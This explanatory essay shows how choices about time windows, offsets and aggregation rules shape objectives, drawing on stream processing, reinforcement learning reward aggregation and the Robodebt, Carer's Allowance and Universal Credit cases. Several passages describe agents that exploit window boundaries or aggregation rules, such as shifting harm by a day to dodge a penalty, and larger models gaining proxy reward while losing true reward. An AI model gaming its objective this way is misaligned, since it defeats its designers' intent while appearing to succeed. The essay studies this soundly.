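# Temporal aggregation as a hidden source of misspecified objectives

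## What temporal aggregation is and how it becomes part of an objective

Temporal aggregation means combining events or values that occur at different times into one number per period. For example, a shop adds up individual sales into a monthly total, and a fitness watch converts heartbeats into beats per minute. Systems that learn from data, pay people or score performance over time nearly always do this, and someone has to decide how long the periods are, where they start and how to combine what falls inside them. Once a system adjusts its behaviour to raise or lower the resulting number, these decisions are part of its goal, even though they look like bookkeeping.

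In an invented example, two policies, A and B, cause harm over eight days, and a penalty applies to every two-day window in which the harm totals 5 or more.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy A | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Policy B | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 12 |

If the windows start on day 1, they cover days 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8. A's totals are 6, 0, 6 and 0, so it gets two penalties. B's totals are all 3, so it gets none. If the windows start on day 2, A's totals are all 3 and B's are 6, 0 and 6, so B gets two penalties and A gets none. B's pattern of harm is the same as A's, one day later. An agent that learns from this penalty can therefore avoid it entirely by shifting its harm by a day, without reducing the harm.

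### The separate choices

A window is the stretch of time over which a system combines values, and its length and starting point define it. The penalty above involves six decisions about time, but the sentence describing it includes only three of them (the unit, the length and the rule).

- The unit of time is the finest interval that the records distinguish, here a day. Harm at ten to midnight and harm at ten past belong to different days, however close together they are.
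- The window length is two days. With one-day windows neither policy would ever reach 5, and with a single eight-day window each would get one penalty.
- The offset is where the windows start, with their length unchanged. This is the choice that swaps the penalties between A and B.
- The aggregation rule is the function that combines the values within a window, such as the sum, mean, maximum or last value. If it were the maximum, no window would score above 3.
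- Partial windows are the stubs at either end. Starting on day 2 strands day 1 and day 8, and the count above ignored them. Scale day 1 up to a full window and A's harm of 3 becomes 6, so A gets a penalty after all.
- Late records need a rule too. If the report of A's harm on day 2 comes in on day 5, the system can reopen the first window, put the harm in a later window or throw the report away. Throwing it away removes one of A's two penalties.

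The position of the cuts between windows matters when the objective applies a non-linear rule to each window's number, such as a threshold, a cap, a maximum or a pass mark. If the penalty had been proportional to the harm in each window, the windows would have added up to 12 for both policies wherever the cuts fell, provided no stub or late record dropped out.

Geographers have measured the effect in real records. Cheng and Adepeju (2014), in *Modifiable Temporal Unit Problem (MTUP) and Its Effect on Space-Time Cluster Detection*, searched thirteen months of reported crime in the London Borough of Camden for clusters in space and time. They separately varied the interval length, the starting point of the intervals and the overall span of the data. When they changed only the day on which weeks started, the number of shoplifting clusters ranged from four (Tuesday or Sunday) to seven (Friday).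 The search found one burglary cluster for each of six starting days, though not always in the same place, and none for Sunday. The Sunday result also depended on a threshold, because the best candidate had a p-value of 0.056, just above the 0.05 cut-off. Clusters of violent crime barely changed, and most of the clusters that survived every change had p-values below 0.005. The choice of intervals therefore seems to affect mainly the marginal patterns.

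### Fixed, sliding and session windows

Engineers who process continuous streams of data have had to make these choices explicit, because a stream has no natural end at which to add things up. *The Dataflow Model* (Akidau, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2015) describes the scheme Google developed for this. Fixed windows have a set size and follow one another without overlap, like calendar days. Sliding windows have a set size and a separate interval between starts, so they can overlap, as when an hour-long window starts every minute. A session window collects one user's events and closes when a set time passes with no new ones.

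In the eight-day example, sliding windows that start every day catch every two-day burst, so A and B get two penalties each. The result no longer depends on the offset, but most days now count in two windows. Session windows also treat A and B alike, since they move with the harm, but they require choosing how many quiet days end a session. With two quiet days, each policy has two sessions of 6 and gets two penalties, while with four, each has a single session of 12 and gets one penalty.

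Akidau and colleagues give an example of ten small values that sum to 51. The sums are 14, 22, 3 and 12 in fixed two-minute windows, and 39 and 12 in sessions with a one-minute timeout.

Totals also depend on whether windows are defined by event time, when something happened, or processing time, when the system observed it. The two differ most when data arrive late, as when somebody watches videos on an offline phone and the phone uploads its log days later. Grouping the ten values by minute of arrival gives totals of 12, 10, 11 and 18. Grouping them by event time gives the two-minute totals above, but only after a correction, because a 9 arrives late. The first window initially reports 5 and later changes to 14. The motivating case in *The Dataflow Model* is a video provider that bills advertisers for viewing, so such a gap can change what advertisers are charged. One Google team that processed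 resource usage left the company's existing platform because it had no principled way to issue such corrections. A model that trains on the first figure and never receives the second has learned from a total that is 9 too low.

### Rewards and the rule that combines them

Reinforcement learning trains a system, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent finds itself in some state, such as a position on a game board. It takes an action, receives a number as its reward and moves to a new state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. An episode is one run of the task from a starting state to an end, whether the task itself finishes or a time limit cuts it off. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode or an unlimited future, usually with later rewards discounted:

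G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards in order, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight for each step of delay. If γ is 0.9, a reward that comes ten steps later counts for about a third as much.

Training pushes the agent towards policies with a high expected return, and the return is already a temporal aggregate. Its window is the episode and its rule is a discounted sum. The general form of the objective is

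J(π) = E[ agg(r₁, r₂, …, r_T) ]

where π is the policy, E averages over chance, T is the last step and agg is whatever rule turns the sequence into one number. The rewards say what each moment is worth. They do not settle which sequence of moments is best, as four invented behaviours show (the highest score under each rule is in bold).

| Behaviour | Rewards | Sum | Mean | Maximum | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
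| P | 5, 1, 5, 1, 5 | **17** | 3.4 | 5 | 1 |
| Q | 6, 2 | 8 | **4** | 6 | 2 |
| R | 0, 9, 0 | 9 | 3 | **9** | 0 |
| S | 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 3 | 3 | **3** |

Each rule ranks a different option first, given the same rewards. Q has the highest mean because it stops early, before any lower rewards can reduce its average. Discounting can also change the ranking. With γ at 0.9, the sum is still higher for P than for Q (14.0 to 7.8), but with γ at 0.4 it is higher for Q (6.8 to 6.4).

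In *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison with trained agents, changing only the rule for combining rewards. Their method covers any rule that a program can compute one reward at a time while keeping a small running record. This includes the sum, which requires a running total, and the mean, which requires a total and a count, but not the median, which requires the whole list. In a three-by-four grid, each step carried a small penalty and reaching the far corner earned a positive reward. Training on the discounted maximum made the agent indifferent to the penalties along the way, and training on the discounted minimum made it avoid risk.

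The differences were starker in Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. With the discounted sum, the lander came down smoothly and saved fuel. With the discounted maximum, it thrust aggressively and flew erratically, which made hard landings more likely. With the minimum, it descended cautiously. Subtracting the variance of the rewards from their sum, a reasonable-sounding way to favor steadiness, kept the lander in the air until the mission ended. A good landing brings one very large reward and a crash brings one very large penalty. Both add variance, so the lander avoided them by hovering.

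The Lunar Lander scores average only four random seeds per rule, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but the scores differ in the directions one would expect from the arithmetic. Tang and colleagues offer these rules as a tool, with which a designer who cares about the worst moment can optimize it directly without reworking the rewards. The results are also a warning, because a designer who accepts the default rule without thinking about it is still choosing how the agent will behave.

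The eight-day penalty fits the same form. Write h(t) for the harm on day t and s for the day on which the first window starts. The score is then

J(s) = −(the number of k = 0, 1, 2, … for which h(s + 2k) + h(s + 2k + 1) ≥ 5)

with stubs left out. J(1) is −2 for A and 0 for B, and J(2) is 0 for A and −2 for B. The offset s is a parameter of the objective in exactly the sense that the threshold of 5 is, although only the threshold is likely to come up in a meeting.

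### Time choices as misspecification

A misspecified objective is a goal, as written into a system, that ranks outcomes differently from what its designers wanted. It makes reward hacking possible, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers would not want. Whether the two-day penalty is misspecified depends on its purpose. If the designers cared about total harm, they wanted A and B to be penalized equally, and the penalty fails to do this with either offset. But a window can be right when the underlying process follows the same cycle. If the harm is a pollutant that builds up in a tank, and staff empty the tank every second evening, then the pairs of days can match the periods between emptyings, and one of the two policies really is worse.

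Even an error as small as a one-day shift may do a lot of damage. *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes (Van Roy, 2025), describes an agent that can reach a goal with a large reward M only by passing through an intermediate state with a reward of −1 per step. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to an ordinary state with a reward of 0, where it usually spends a very long time before it can try again. If the designer instead gives the intermediate state a reward of M/20 because it leads to the goal, the best policy under this reward is to stay in the intermediate state forever. The true average reward of that policy is −1 per step, the lowest any policy can get. Van Roy chose the example to be vivid, and its error is in which state earns reward, not in the window. Still, it shows that a slightly wrong objective is not guaranteed to produce only slightly wrong behaviour.

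*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts such errors into categories. In misweighting, the proxy (the reward used in training) includes the right considerations but weights them wrongly. In an ontological error, the proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same concept, such as average vehicle speed instead of commuting time. In a scope error, the proxy measures the right things over too narrow a domain, and the paper gives time and space as examples of domains. For instance, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

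The same paper tested nine faulty proxies in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. Training on the proxy lowered the true reward in five of the nine cases. One of those five was the only scope error tested, a reward that monitored speed just near a highway merge. That error was spatial, so the study did not test errors of temporal scope, although its scheme includes them.

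Scope also fits some time choices better than others. It fits a window that closes before the consequences of an action arrive, or an episode that stops too soon. The offset is closer to misweighting. Windows that start on day 1 cover almost the same days as windows that start on day 2, but the offset determines which harms share a window, and so how much each one counts. Replacing a sum with a maximum is arguably ontological, since it swaps one notion of a good run for another.

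Pan and colleagues found that larger models often earned more proxy reward and less true reward than smaller ones, and that in four of the nine cases the behaviour changed abruptly at some model size. If this carries over to choices about temporal aggregation, a badly placed window could look harmless until the learner is capable enough to discover that it can gain reward by straddling a boundary.

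### Why the choice stays hidden

People argue about what to measure and how much weight to give it because both appear in the statement of the goal. "No more than 5 units of harm in two days" leaves out the offset and the treatment of late records, though it reads as complete. Those choices are usually made in a database query, a default setting or a payroll calendar, and whoever made them may not have known that a goal depended on them.

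Apache Flink is a widely used open-source system for processing event streams. Its tutorial, *Streaming Analytics*, lists behaviors that surprise users, based on their questions. Time windows line up with the clock, not with the start of the program, so an hour-long window in a program launched at 12:05 closes at 1:00, after 55 minutes. Flink drops late events unless the programmer arranges otherwise. A window with no events produces no result, which matters if a later step averages the results. With windows that start on day 1, policy A's results are 6, 0, 6 and 0, an average of 3 per window. If days without harm leave no record, the two empty windows are left out and the average is 6. According to the reference page, *Windows*, windows also follow universal time unless the programmer supplies an offset, which for China is minus eight hours. Without it, a daily limit for users in Shanghai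 would reset at eight in the morning.

By default, the Python data library pandas counts its time bins from midnight on the first day of the data. An example in its documentation sums nine readings, taken seven minutes apart, in 17-minute bins. The default gives sums of 0, 9, 21, 54 and 24, while counting from 1 January 1970 gives 0, 18, 27, 39 and 24. An alarm with a threshold of 50 would go off only with the default bins. Most bins include their left edge, but weekly and monthly bins include their right. Gorelli (2024), in *Why you probably shouldn't be using `df.resample('M')`*, predicts that a roomful of data scientists would disagree about which monthly bin a reading from one in the morning on 31 January falls into. In Gorelli's own example, the command he recommends gives the same averages, so the danger there is misreading the output.

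An offset may have nothing to do with the data. Akidau and colleagues mention that systems sometimes shift each user's fixed windows by a random amount to spread the computing load. Under the eight-day penalty, two people with identical records could then get different results because their windows started at different times.

Payroll calendars work in much the same way outside software. An employer that pays every four weeks makes thirteen payments a year, so one calendar month usually contains two. The employer did not choose the pay date with any benefit rule in mind, but a rule that totals income by the month will count the worker as better off in that month, and one that spreads a year's pay evenly will not reflect the extra payment.

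## Averaging income in benefits calculation

Many benefits fall as the recipient's earnings rise, so the rules must set a period for counting them. Pay records often cover a longer period. An official or a program then has to split the total, most easily by dividing it evenly, as if the person had earned the same amount in every period. This gives the correct payment only under fairly narrow conditions.

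### When an average gives the correct payment

Take an invented benefit that pays up to $500 a fortnight. Recipients can earn $100 without any deduction, and each further dollar reduces the payment by 50 cents, so the payment reaches zero at $1,100. If b(y) is the payment in a fortnight with income y, then

- b(y) = 500 when y is at most 100
- b(y) = 550 − 0.5y when y is between 100 and 1,100
- b(y) = 0 when y is above 1,100.

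Suppose someone claims for n fortnights and her income stays in the middle range throughout. Her correct total is

(550 − 0.5y₁) + … + (550 − 0.5yₙ) = 550n − 0.5(y₁ + … + yₙ) = n × b(ȳ)

where ȳ is her average income over those fortnights. Only the sum of the incomes appears in the result, so their timing makes no difference. Somebody who earns $200 and then $1,000 gets $450 and then $50, and somebody who earns $600 twice gets $250 twice. Both end up with $500.

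This relies on two things. The payment has to be a straight-line function of income over the whole range in which the person's income moved, and the person must have claimed in every period that goes into the average. The second requirement is easy to overlook. Imagine a woman who earns $1,000 a fortnight for half a year without claiming, then $200 a fortnight for the other half while claiming. Both incomes are on the straight part of the graph, and she correctly receives $450 a fortnight. Her average over the year is $600, which would entitle her to only $250. Averaging therefore produces a false debt of $200 for each of 13 fortnights, or $2,600. (If income never changes, neither requirement matters, because the average equals every single amount.)

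The graph of this benefit bends upwards at one point, where it is convex, and downwards at another, where it is concave. Jensen's inequality gives the direction of the error at each bend. For a convex function, the average of the function's values is at least as large as its value at the average, and for a concave function it is at most as large.

- At $100, where deductions start, the graph is concave and averaging gives too high a payment. Incomes of $0 and $200 bring payments of $500 and $450, or $950 in total, but two fortnights at the average of $100 would bring $1,000.
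- At $1,100, where the payment reaches zero, the graph is convex and averaging gives too low a payment. Incomes of $600 and $1,600 bring $250 and nothing. Two fortnights at the average of $1,100 would bring nothing at all, so the $250 looks like an overpayment.

People who move between full-time work and no work cross both bends in the payment schedule. Suppose a worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights without claiming benefits, then loses the job and claims for 13 fortnights with no income. She correctly receives $500 a fortnight, or $6,500 in total. Her income averages $1,000 a fortnight over the year, and at that income the payment would be $50 a fortnight, or $650 for the 13 fortnights she claimed. Averaging therefore produces a false debt of $5,850.

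Most of this error comes from the bend at zero. If she had claimed all year and received nothing while in work, the correct total would still be $6,500, but averaging would give 26 payments of $50, or $1,300. The false debt would be $5,200, or $200 a fortnight. The bend at zero adds $225 a fortnight to the debt, and the bend at $100 subtracts $25.

### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's government averaged the incomes of hundreds of thousands of people in a debt-recovery program that became known as Robodebt. The law set entitlement by the fortnight, and recipients reported their income every fortnight, but the tax office's records of pay reported by employers covered longer periods.

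*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), the Federal Court judgment approving a settlement with the people affected, describes how the system worked. The system took a person's pay from the tax data, spread it evenly over the fortnights under review and compared the result with the income the person had reported. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, the system automatically sent a letter giving the person until a set date to confirm or correct the figures. If the person sent too little information or none, the system treated the original reports as wrong and the averaged amount as the person's income in every fortnight. It then sent a demand for the calculated overpayment.

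Whoever claims a debt normally has to prove it, but this scheme made recipients disprove theirs with payslips, bank statements and letters from former employers. Some of these documents were years old, because the scheme went back as far as the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator. The scheme's mistake was to calculate the amount owed from the average whenever nobody supplied better evidence. A mismatch between the average and someone's reports may still be a good reason to look more closely.

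About 202,000 of the roughly 648,000 people in the class action had debts that officials ended up calculating largely from payslips and other documents rather than by averaging, and Murphy thought their claims were weak. The data matching probably found real overpayments among them.

Few recipients with earnings had the steady pay that might have limited the harm from averaging. Peter Whiteford, a social security researcher at the Australian National University, examined government records from 2010–11 to 2018–19 and summarised the results on Austaxpolicy in 2023. Among recipients with earnings, income was stable over a financial year for less than 3% of those on youth payments, around 5% of those on Newstart (the unemployment payment of the time) or the student payment Austudy, and 5–10% of those on parenting payments. Of those with variable incomes, more than 90% had periods when their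 income differed from their average by over $100 a fortnight, and more than 80% had periods when it differed by over $200.

Averaging also assumes that people claim in every averaged period, but many did not. About 783,000 people were receiving Newstart at the start of 2015–16, and during the year around 500,000 joined and 325,000 left. Whiteford found that most unemployed and student recipients received payments for only part of the year.

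Deanna Amato, who brought the test case against the scheme, had almost the same history as the worker in the invented example. She worked full time for the first six months of a tax year, then stopped to study and claimed Austudy for the rest. Australia's tax year starts in July and its academic year starts around January, so new students are especially likely to have this pattern. The system spread her wages over the whole year, including the months she was studying.

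### How the scheme survived and what it cost

Officials had heard about the problem before the scheme began. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, a second Federal Court judge, Beach (2026), quotes findings on this from the Royal Commission, a public inquiry. In late 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required the use of actual fortnightly income. Policy staff warned that debts calculated by averaging might be wrong. A minute to ministers in February 2015 noted that the law would need to change. By 3 March, the proposal drafted for Cabinet stated that no legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would stay the same.

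Section 1's examples of hidden time choices involved default settings and payroll calendars, where perhaps nobody noticed the choice. In this case people had noticed, but the choice then disappeared from the document that Cabinet had to approve. The document still included the savings the government expected from the package of measures, which were $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through income matching. A false debt that somebody paid would presumably have counted towards that total just as a real one did.

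By late 2016 the scheme was sending out more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the legal magazine LSJ. By the end of May 2017 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had issued about 29 decisions rejecting averaged tax data as a basis for a debt. The government neither followed these decisions nor appealed them to a court, whose ruling would have settled the question. It conceded only on 27 November 2019, when it consented to a court declaration that Amato's debt was invalid.

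By then the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly $4,000 each, and had collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. It withdrew the debts and promised refunds. In June 2021 Murphy approved a further $112 million, including legal costs, and declarations that debts were invalid where the government had relied only on averaged tax data and had no evidence that the person was likely to have earned at a constant rate. This matches the algebra quite well, since spreading a year's pay evenly is always safe only when income is constant.

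Murphy called the affair "a massive failure of public administration", but he saw little evidence that senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission, set up in August 2022, then heard from 115 witnesses and made thousands of internal documents public. Its July 2023 report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". According to JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023), a sealed chapter recommended referring several individuals for civil or criminal action.

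The new documents also allowed a new legal claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. Beach approved a second settlement on 23 June 2026, for up to $548.5 million on top of the earlier $112 million. Because the parties settled, no court has tried the new claim. People who had paid money towards averaged debts can take a fixed $1,750, and others who show that a debt harmed them can take $1,000. People with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment, and the last of those payments should arrive by the end of July 2028. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt contributed to the death.

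The New Daily's *robodebt settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. The cancelled debts and the two settlements add up to about that amount, so most of the reported cost is money that nobody owed.

### A weekly limit with a cliff edge

The UK had the opposite problem with Carer's Allowance, a weekly benefit for people who spend at least 35 hours a week caring for a disabled person. The law allowed averaging, but the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) hardly ever did it, so carers ran up debts.

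In the 2025/26 financial year, Carer's Allowance was £83.30 a week, and a carer could earn up to £196 a week after tax and certain expenses. Anyone who earned a penny more lost the whole allowance for that week. A payment that drops to zero in a single step is neither convex nor concave, so Jensen's inequality doesn't determine whether averaging earnings will overstate or understate what a carer is owed. If the average is within the limit, the carer qualifies for every week in the averaging period, and if it is above the limit, the carer qualifies for none.

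Consider two invented carers, Ann and Bea, over four weeks. Each has one week at £260.

| | Weekly earnings | Average | Paid if each week counts separately | Paid if averaged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | £150, £150, £150, £260 | £177.50 | £249.90 | £333.20 |
| Bea | £180, £180, £180, £260 | £200.00 | £249.90 | £0 |

Without averaging, each of them loses one week's allowance. With averaging, Ann keeps the allowance for all four weeks, while Bea loses it for all four, a further £249.90, because her average is £4 over the limit. Carers therefore benefit from averaging only when their average is under the limit, and they need to know in advance whether their earnings will be averaged.

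According to the government-commissioned *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* (Sayce, 2025), carers could not know over what period their earnings would be averaged. The government's website told them that their earnings might be averaged, but did not give the period. Many assumed that it was a tax year. In research carried out in 2020/21, DWP staff had named this belief as a main reason for overpayments. One carer rang eight or nine times about averaging and kept getting different answers.

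From 2019 to 2024, DWP detected earnings-related overpayments for one in five claimants who also had paid work. The real share could be considerably higher, since the department examined only about half of the alerts it received from the tax authority. A claimant who exceeded the limit all year, even slightly, would owe over £4,300 at 2025/26 rates. DWP asked one carer to repay more than £10,000 for only just exceeding the limit, in one year by an average of 48p a week.

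The algorithm that selected which alerts to check also had a poorly specified objective. Sayce found that it was designed to find as much overpayment as possible, and that DWP could meet its financial targets by checking only half the alerts. Meanwhile, many debts kept growing. This kind of target gives more credit for finding a large debt late than for stopping a small one early, which probably nobody intended. DWP has since committed to checking every alert.

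### What the regulation allows

Under regulation 8(3) of the Social Security Benefit (Computation of Earnings) Regulations 1996, an official "may" use a claimant's average weekly earnings when those earnings fluctuate and have changed more than once, or when the claimant's regular pattern of work includes weeks without work. If there is a recognisable cycle of work, the average covers one complete cycle. Otherwise it covers five weeks, or any other period that allows the official to determine the average "more accurately".

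That wording leaves most of the decision to the official. Suppose Bea's four-week pattern of work and pay repeats. Whether she passes then depends only on which weeks the official averages. An official who recognises the cycle averages over four weeks and gets £200, so Bea fails. One who sees no cycle and uses five weeks gets exactly £196 if they include a single £260 week, so Bea passes. If the five weeks begin with a £260 week, they also end with one, so the average is £212 and Bea fails.

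Tribunals have not settled how earnings should be averaged. As Sayce recounts, a 2003 decision pointed out that an average over any period is accurate if the arithmetic is correct, so "more accurately" cannot be taken quite literally. The choice of period was a matter of judgment and might have no right answer. In a 2012 case, the judge held that officials should calculate earnings as they would have done at the time, without trying to guess the future. DWP took this to mean that it could average only forwards, over a pattern it already knew about. But a 2023 decision averaged earnings using figures that no official could have had in the week concerned. In a widely reported case in early 2025, a lower tribunal averaged a carer's income over a full year, which removed the whole overpayment. Decisions at that level do not bind other cases, and DWP did not appeal some that it lost because a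 higher tribunal might have ruled against its approach for everyone.

DWP's internal rule was much narrower. Its 2020 guidance set such strict conditions that several staff told Sayce they had never had a case that met them. When DWP classed people as irregular earners, it assessed each of their weeks separately, so the claimants whose pay varied most could not have it averaged. Sayce concluded that the 2020 guidance was inconsistent with the regulations. In the UK Government's *Government Response to the Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* (2025), ministers went further and accepted that the guidance had been wrong since 2015.

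Australia's agency averaged income over longer periods than the fortnights the law required, while the UK's agency used weeks even though the law allowed longer periods. Both departures from the law created debts, so averaging is not consistently generous or harsh.

### The case for counting by the week

There is a serious argument for the weekly limit. Carer's Allowance is not means-tested, and the limit is a rough check that the carer has 35 hours a week to give. A disabled person who needs help every day gains little from a carer who is absent one week and makes up the hours the next. If Ann earned the £260 by working extra shifts, an average hides the one week in which care might have fallen short. Sayce heard this concern and thought it may have discouraged DWP from averaging more.

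Earnings are a poor measure of hours. At the minimum wage, the £196 limit corresponds to 16 hours of work, and the £260 Ann earns in her busiest week to about 21. With 35 hours of care, that week comes to 56 hours out of 168. Better-paid carers reach the limit in fewer hours, and a higher rate for a weekend shift can take someone over it without any extra work.

Often the excess pay was not earned in the week it arrived. Sayce describes a health worker who received a one-off £200 bonus during the pandemic and had to repay about £300 of Carer's Allowance. Others received several months of a delayed pay rise in one lump sum, and DWP counted it all when it arrived. One carer who invoiced monthly incurred an overpayment whenever a client paid late. The same errors occur when a data stream groups events by processing time instead of event time. Some employers use pay periods of four, four and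 five weeks, and carers told the review that DWP had missed the pattern and treated them as ineligible in the five-week period.

So the argument supports a weekly window for hours of care, but supports one for pay only to the extent that pay tracks hours worked. A limit on weekly working hours would fit the purpose better. One carer in DWP's research suggested this, but the department would then need records of hours as well as pay.

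DWP had a second, more practical objection. If it averaged over a year, it might pay someone for the full year before discovering that their average income was too high, leaving them with a debt for the whole year. Sayce considered this very reasonable, but argued that carers who understood the risk should be able to choose a period, such as a month or a year. The government accepted that recommendation only in part, promising clearer letters about how officials had averaged income but not offering a choice of period.

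Any fix must also account for other benefits. Around two-thirds of Carer's Allowance claimants also get Universal Credit, which uses monthly assessment periods and falls by a pound for every pound of Carer's Allowance. A carer with a Carer's Allowance debt may therefore be owed Universal Credit for the same weeks, but the two computer systems are not connected, so carers have had to resolve the discrepancy themselves.

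### The 2026 reassessment and the planned taper

DWP began to reassess old cases on 13 April 2026. The exercise is expected to cover over 200,000 cases and to reduce, cancel or refund debts for around 25,000 carers, according to a ministerial statement, UK Parliament's *Progress on responding to the recommendations from the Independent Review into overpayments* (2026). It has £75 million over three financial years. It covers only overpayments that arose between April 2015 and September 2025 from the faulty guidance on irregular earnings, according to UK Government's *Unpaid carers impacted by unclear guidance to have debts cancelled*. If the estimate is about right, most cases will not change, so faulty averaging probably explains only a minority of these debts.

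DWP did not pause collection while it checked, according to Richmond Carers Centre's *Carer's Allowance Reassessment* (2026), though it will refund any penalty attached to a debt it cancels. Cases were still pending in October 2026, when *Carer's Allowance* (Milne and Timms, 2026), a written parliamentary question and answer, addressed what DWP was telling the people who were waiting. DWP has deleted some of the pay data for older cases under privacy rules, and those carers will have to come forward through an online form.

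The government also plans to remove the cliff edge. HM Treasury's *Everyday fixes to make life easier for millions of Britons* (2026) announced on 26 October that carers would lose £1 of allowance for each £1 they earn above the limit. *End to Carer's Allowance cliff edge announced in Autumn Budget 2026* (Lanyon, 2026) notes that the change will take effect only in the 2030–31 tax year. The cliff edge remains until then. The limit for 2026–27 is £204, so Bea's average of £200 would now be within it.

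A taper would reduce the effect of the choice of window but not eliminate it. At the 2025/26 rates, a £260 week would reduce the allowance by £64, to £19.30. If earnings were counted week by week, Ann and Bea would each receive £269.20 over the four weeks. Averaging would raise this to £333.20 for Ann and £317.20 for Bea. Bea would therefore gain £48 from averaging, whereas under the cliff she loses £249.90 from it.

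If a carer's earnings never exceed £279.30 in a week, the point where the allowance would reach zero, only the concave bend matters and averaging cannot leave the carer worse off. Above that point, the convex bend also matters and averaging can reduce the total. A carer who earned £196 in each of three weeks and £400 in the fourth would receive £249.90 if each week counted separately, but £129.20 if DWP averaged them.

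## Where one period ends and the next begins

Robodebt went wrong because it averaged income over too long a period. A period of the right length can still produce unfair results because of the day it starts. In Universal Credit, the UK's main means-tested benefit for people of working age, some parents lost hundreds of pounds a year because they had claimed near the end of a month.

### Two paydays in one month

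Universal Credit's first monthly assessment period starts on the day a person becomes entitled, normally the day of the claim, and later periods start on the same day of each month. DWP's computer adds up the earnings that employers report for each period and subtracts a work allowance if the claimant has children or a health condition that limits work. It then reduces the benefit by a fixed percentage (the taper) of the remaining earnings.

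Danielle Johnson claimed on 31 August 2017, the day before she started work as a school dinner lady for £472 a month. Her periods therefore ran from the last day of one month to the second-last day of the next. The school paid her on the last working day of the month. If that was also the last day of the month, her pay fell at the start of a new period. If the month ended on a weekend or bank holiday, the school paid her earlier, at the end of the old period, which often already contained the previous month's pay.

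Johnson and three other single mothers took the government to court. The lead judgment in the Court of Appeal's *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), by Lady Justice Rose, lists the dates for 2018. Spring looked like this:

| Assessment period | Paydays in the period |
| --- | --- |
| 31 January – 27 February | 31 January |
| 28 February – 30 March | 28 February and 29 March |
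| 31 March – 29 April | None |
| 30 April – 30 May | 30 April |

Only five of the twelve periods that year contained exactly one payday. Three contained two, and four contained none.

At first sight this should even out, since a low award after two salaries is followed by a high award after none. It does not, because the allowance is lost in any period without earnings. Using the £292 allowance and 63% taper in force at the time of the judgment, the deduction from the benefit in a period with earnings y is

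d(y) = 0.63 × (y − 292) if y is above 292, and 0 otherwise.

If one salary falls in each of two periods, Johnson loses 0.63 × £180 = £113.40 per period, £226.80 in total. If both salaries fall in one period, she loses 0.63 × £652 = £410.76 in that period and nothing in the other. The difference is £183.96, which is 63% of one unused allowance.

This calculation combines her pay from 2017–18 with the allowance from 2020. In 2018 the allowance was £192, so at 63% each unused one cost her £120.96, and four cost about £484. Johnson told the court that she was losing £500 a year. In *Fatally upsetting the computer*, Jed Meers, a legal scholar at the University of York, puts the yearly loss at £1,168 at 2020 rates, but that is the full value of four allowances. The benefit lost is 63% of that, or about £736.

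Rates have changed since then. CPAG's *Universal credit rates* lists an allowance of £427 in 2026/27 for a claimant who gets help with housing costs, and UK Tax Tools' *Universal credit calculator* gives the taper as 55%. An unused allowance would now cost the claimant £234.85.

Claire Woods, another of the four, had a sister who never had the problem because her assessment periods ran from the 15th of one month to the 14th of the next. The benefit rules and the length of the period were the same, but a two-week difference in the boundary was enough to avoid it.

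The swings caused further harm. DWP pays each award after the period ends, so a small award arrives when the second salary may already be spent. Katie Stewart's awards ranged from £219 to £1,418, although no change in her pay or family explained the difference. Erin Barrett fell about £1,800 behind with her rent and had to use food banks.

Some people gained from the same rule. An invented claimant earns £1,500 a month and could get up to £900 in benefit. If one salary falls in each of two periods, she receives £138.96 twice, or £277.92. If both salaries fall in one period, her award for that period drops to zero, but no lower, and she gets the full £900 for the other, which leaves her £622.08 better off. The Social Security Advisory Committee's *Minutes of the meeting held on 7 October 2020* (2020) record that DWP acknowledged some claimants could gain this way. They were likely to be households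 with a fairly well-paid monthly earner and no childcare claim. As with averaging, the direction of the error depends on which bend in the payment schedule the person crosses.

### The defence that the computer needs simple inputs

The government accepted in court that the effect was arbitrary and served no policy aim, but argued that fixing it would do more harm than leaving it. A computer calculates millions of awards each month. This is cheap and quick, but it only works with inputs that need no judgment, such as the amount a person received between two dates. Working out which month a payment really belongs to may require judgment.

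In support of this argument, DWP's witnesses said the system had cost £1.3 billion by September 2018 and was expected to need another £1 billion. One official said that a calculator able to change assessment periods would cost at least many hundreds of millions of pounds. Another put the minimum cost of a fix at £7.35 million, excluding savings lost to delay. Correcting a case by hand would take about an hour and a half.

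The judges accepted part of this. In 2019 a lower court had interpreted the regulations as allowing an adjustment whenever receipts in a period did not reflect the earnings for that period. Rose thought that interpretation would raise the same question about every bonus, commission and lump sum paid to a builder after months of work. She therefore accepted DWP's reading of the regulations, but held that it was irrational not to add a narrow exception for monthly salaries.

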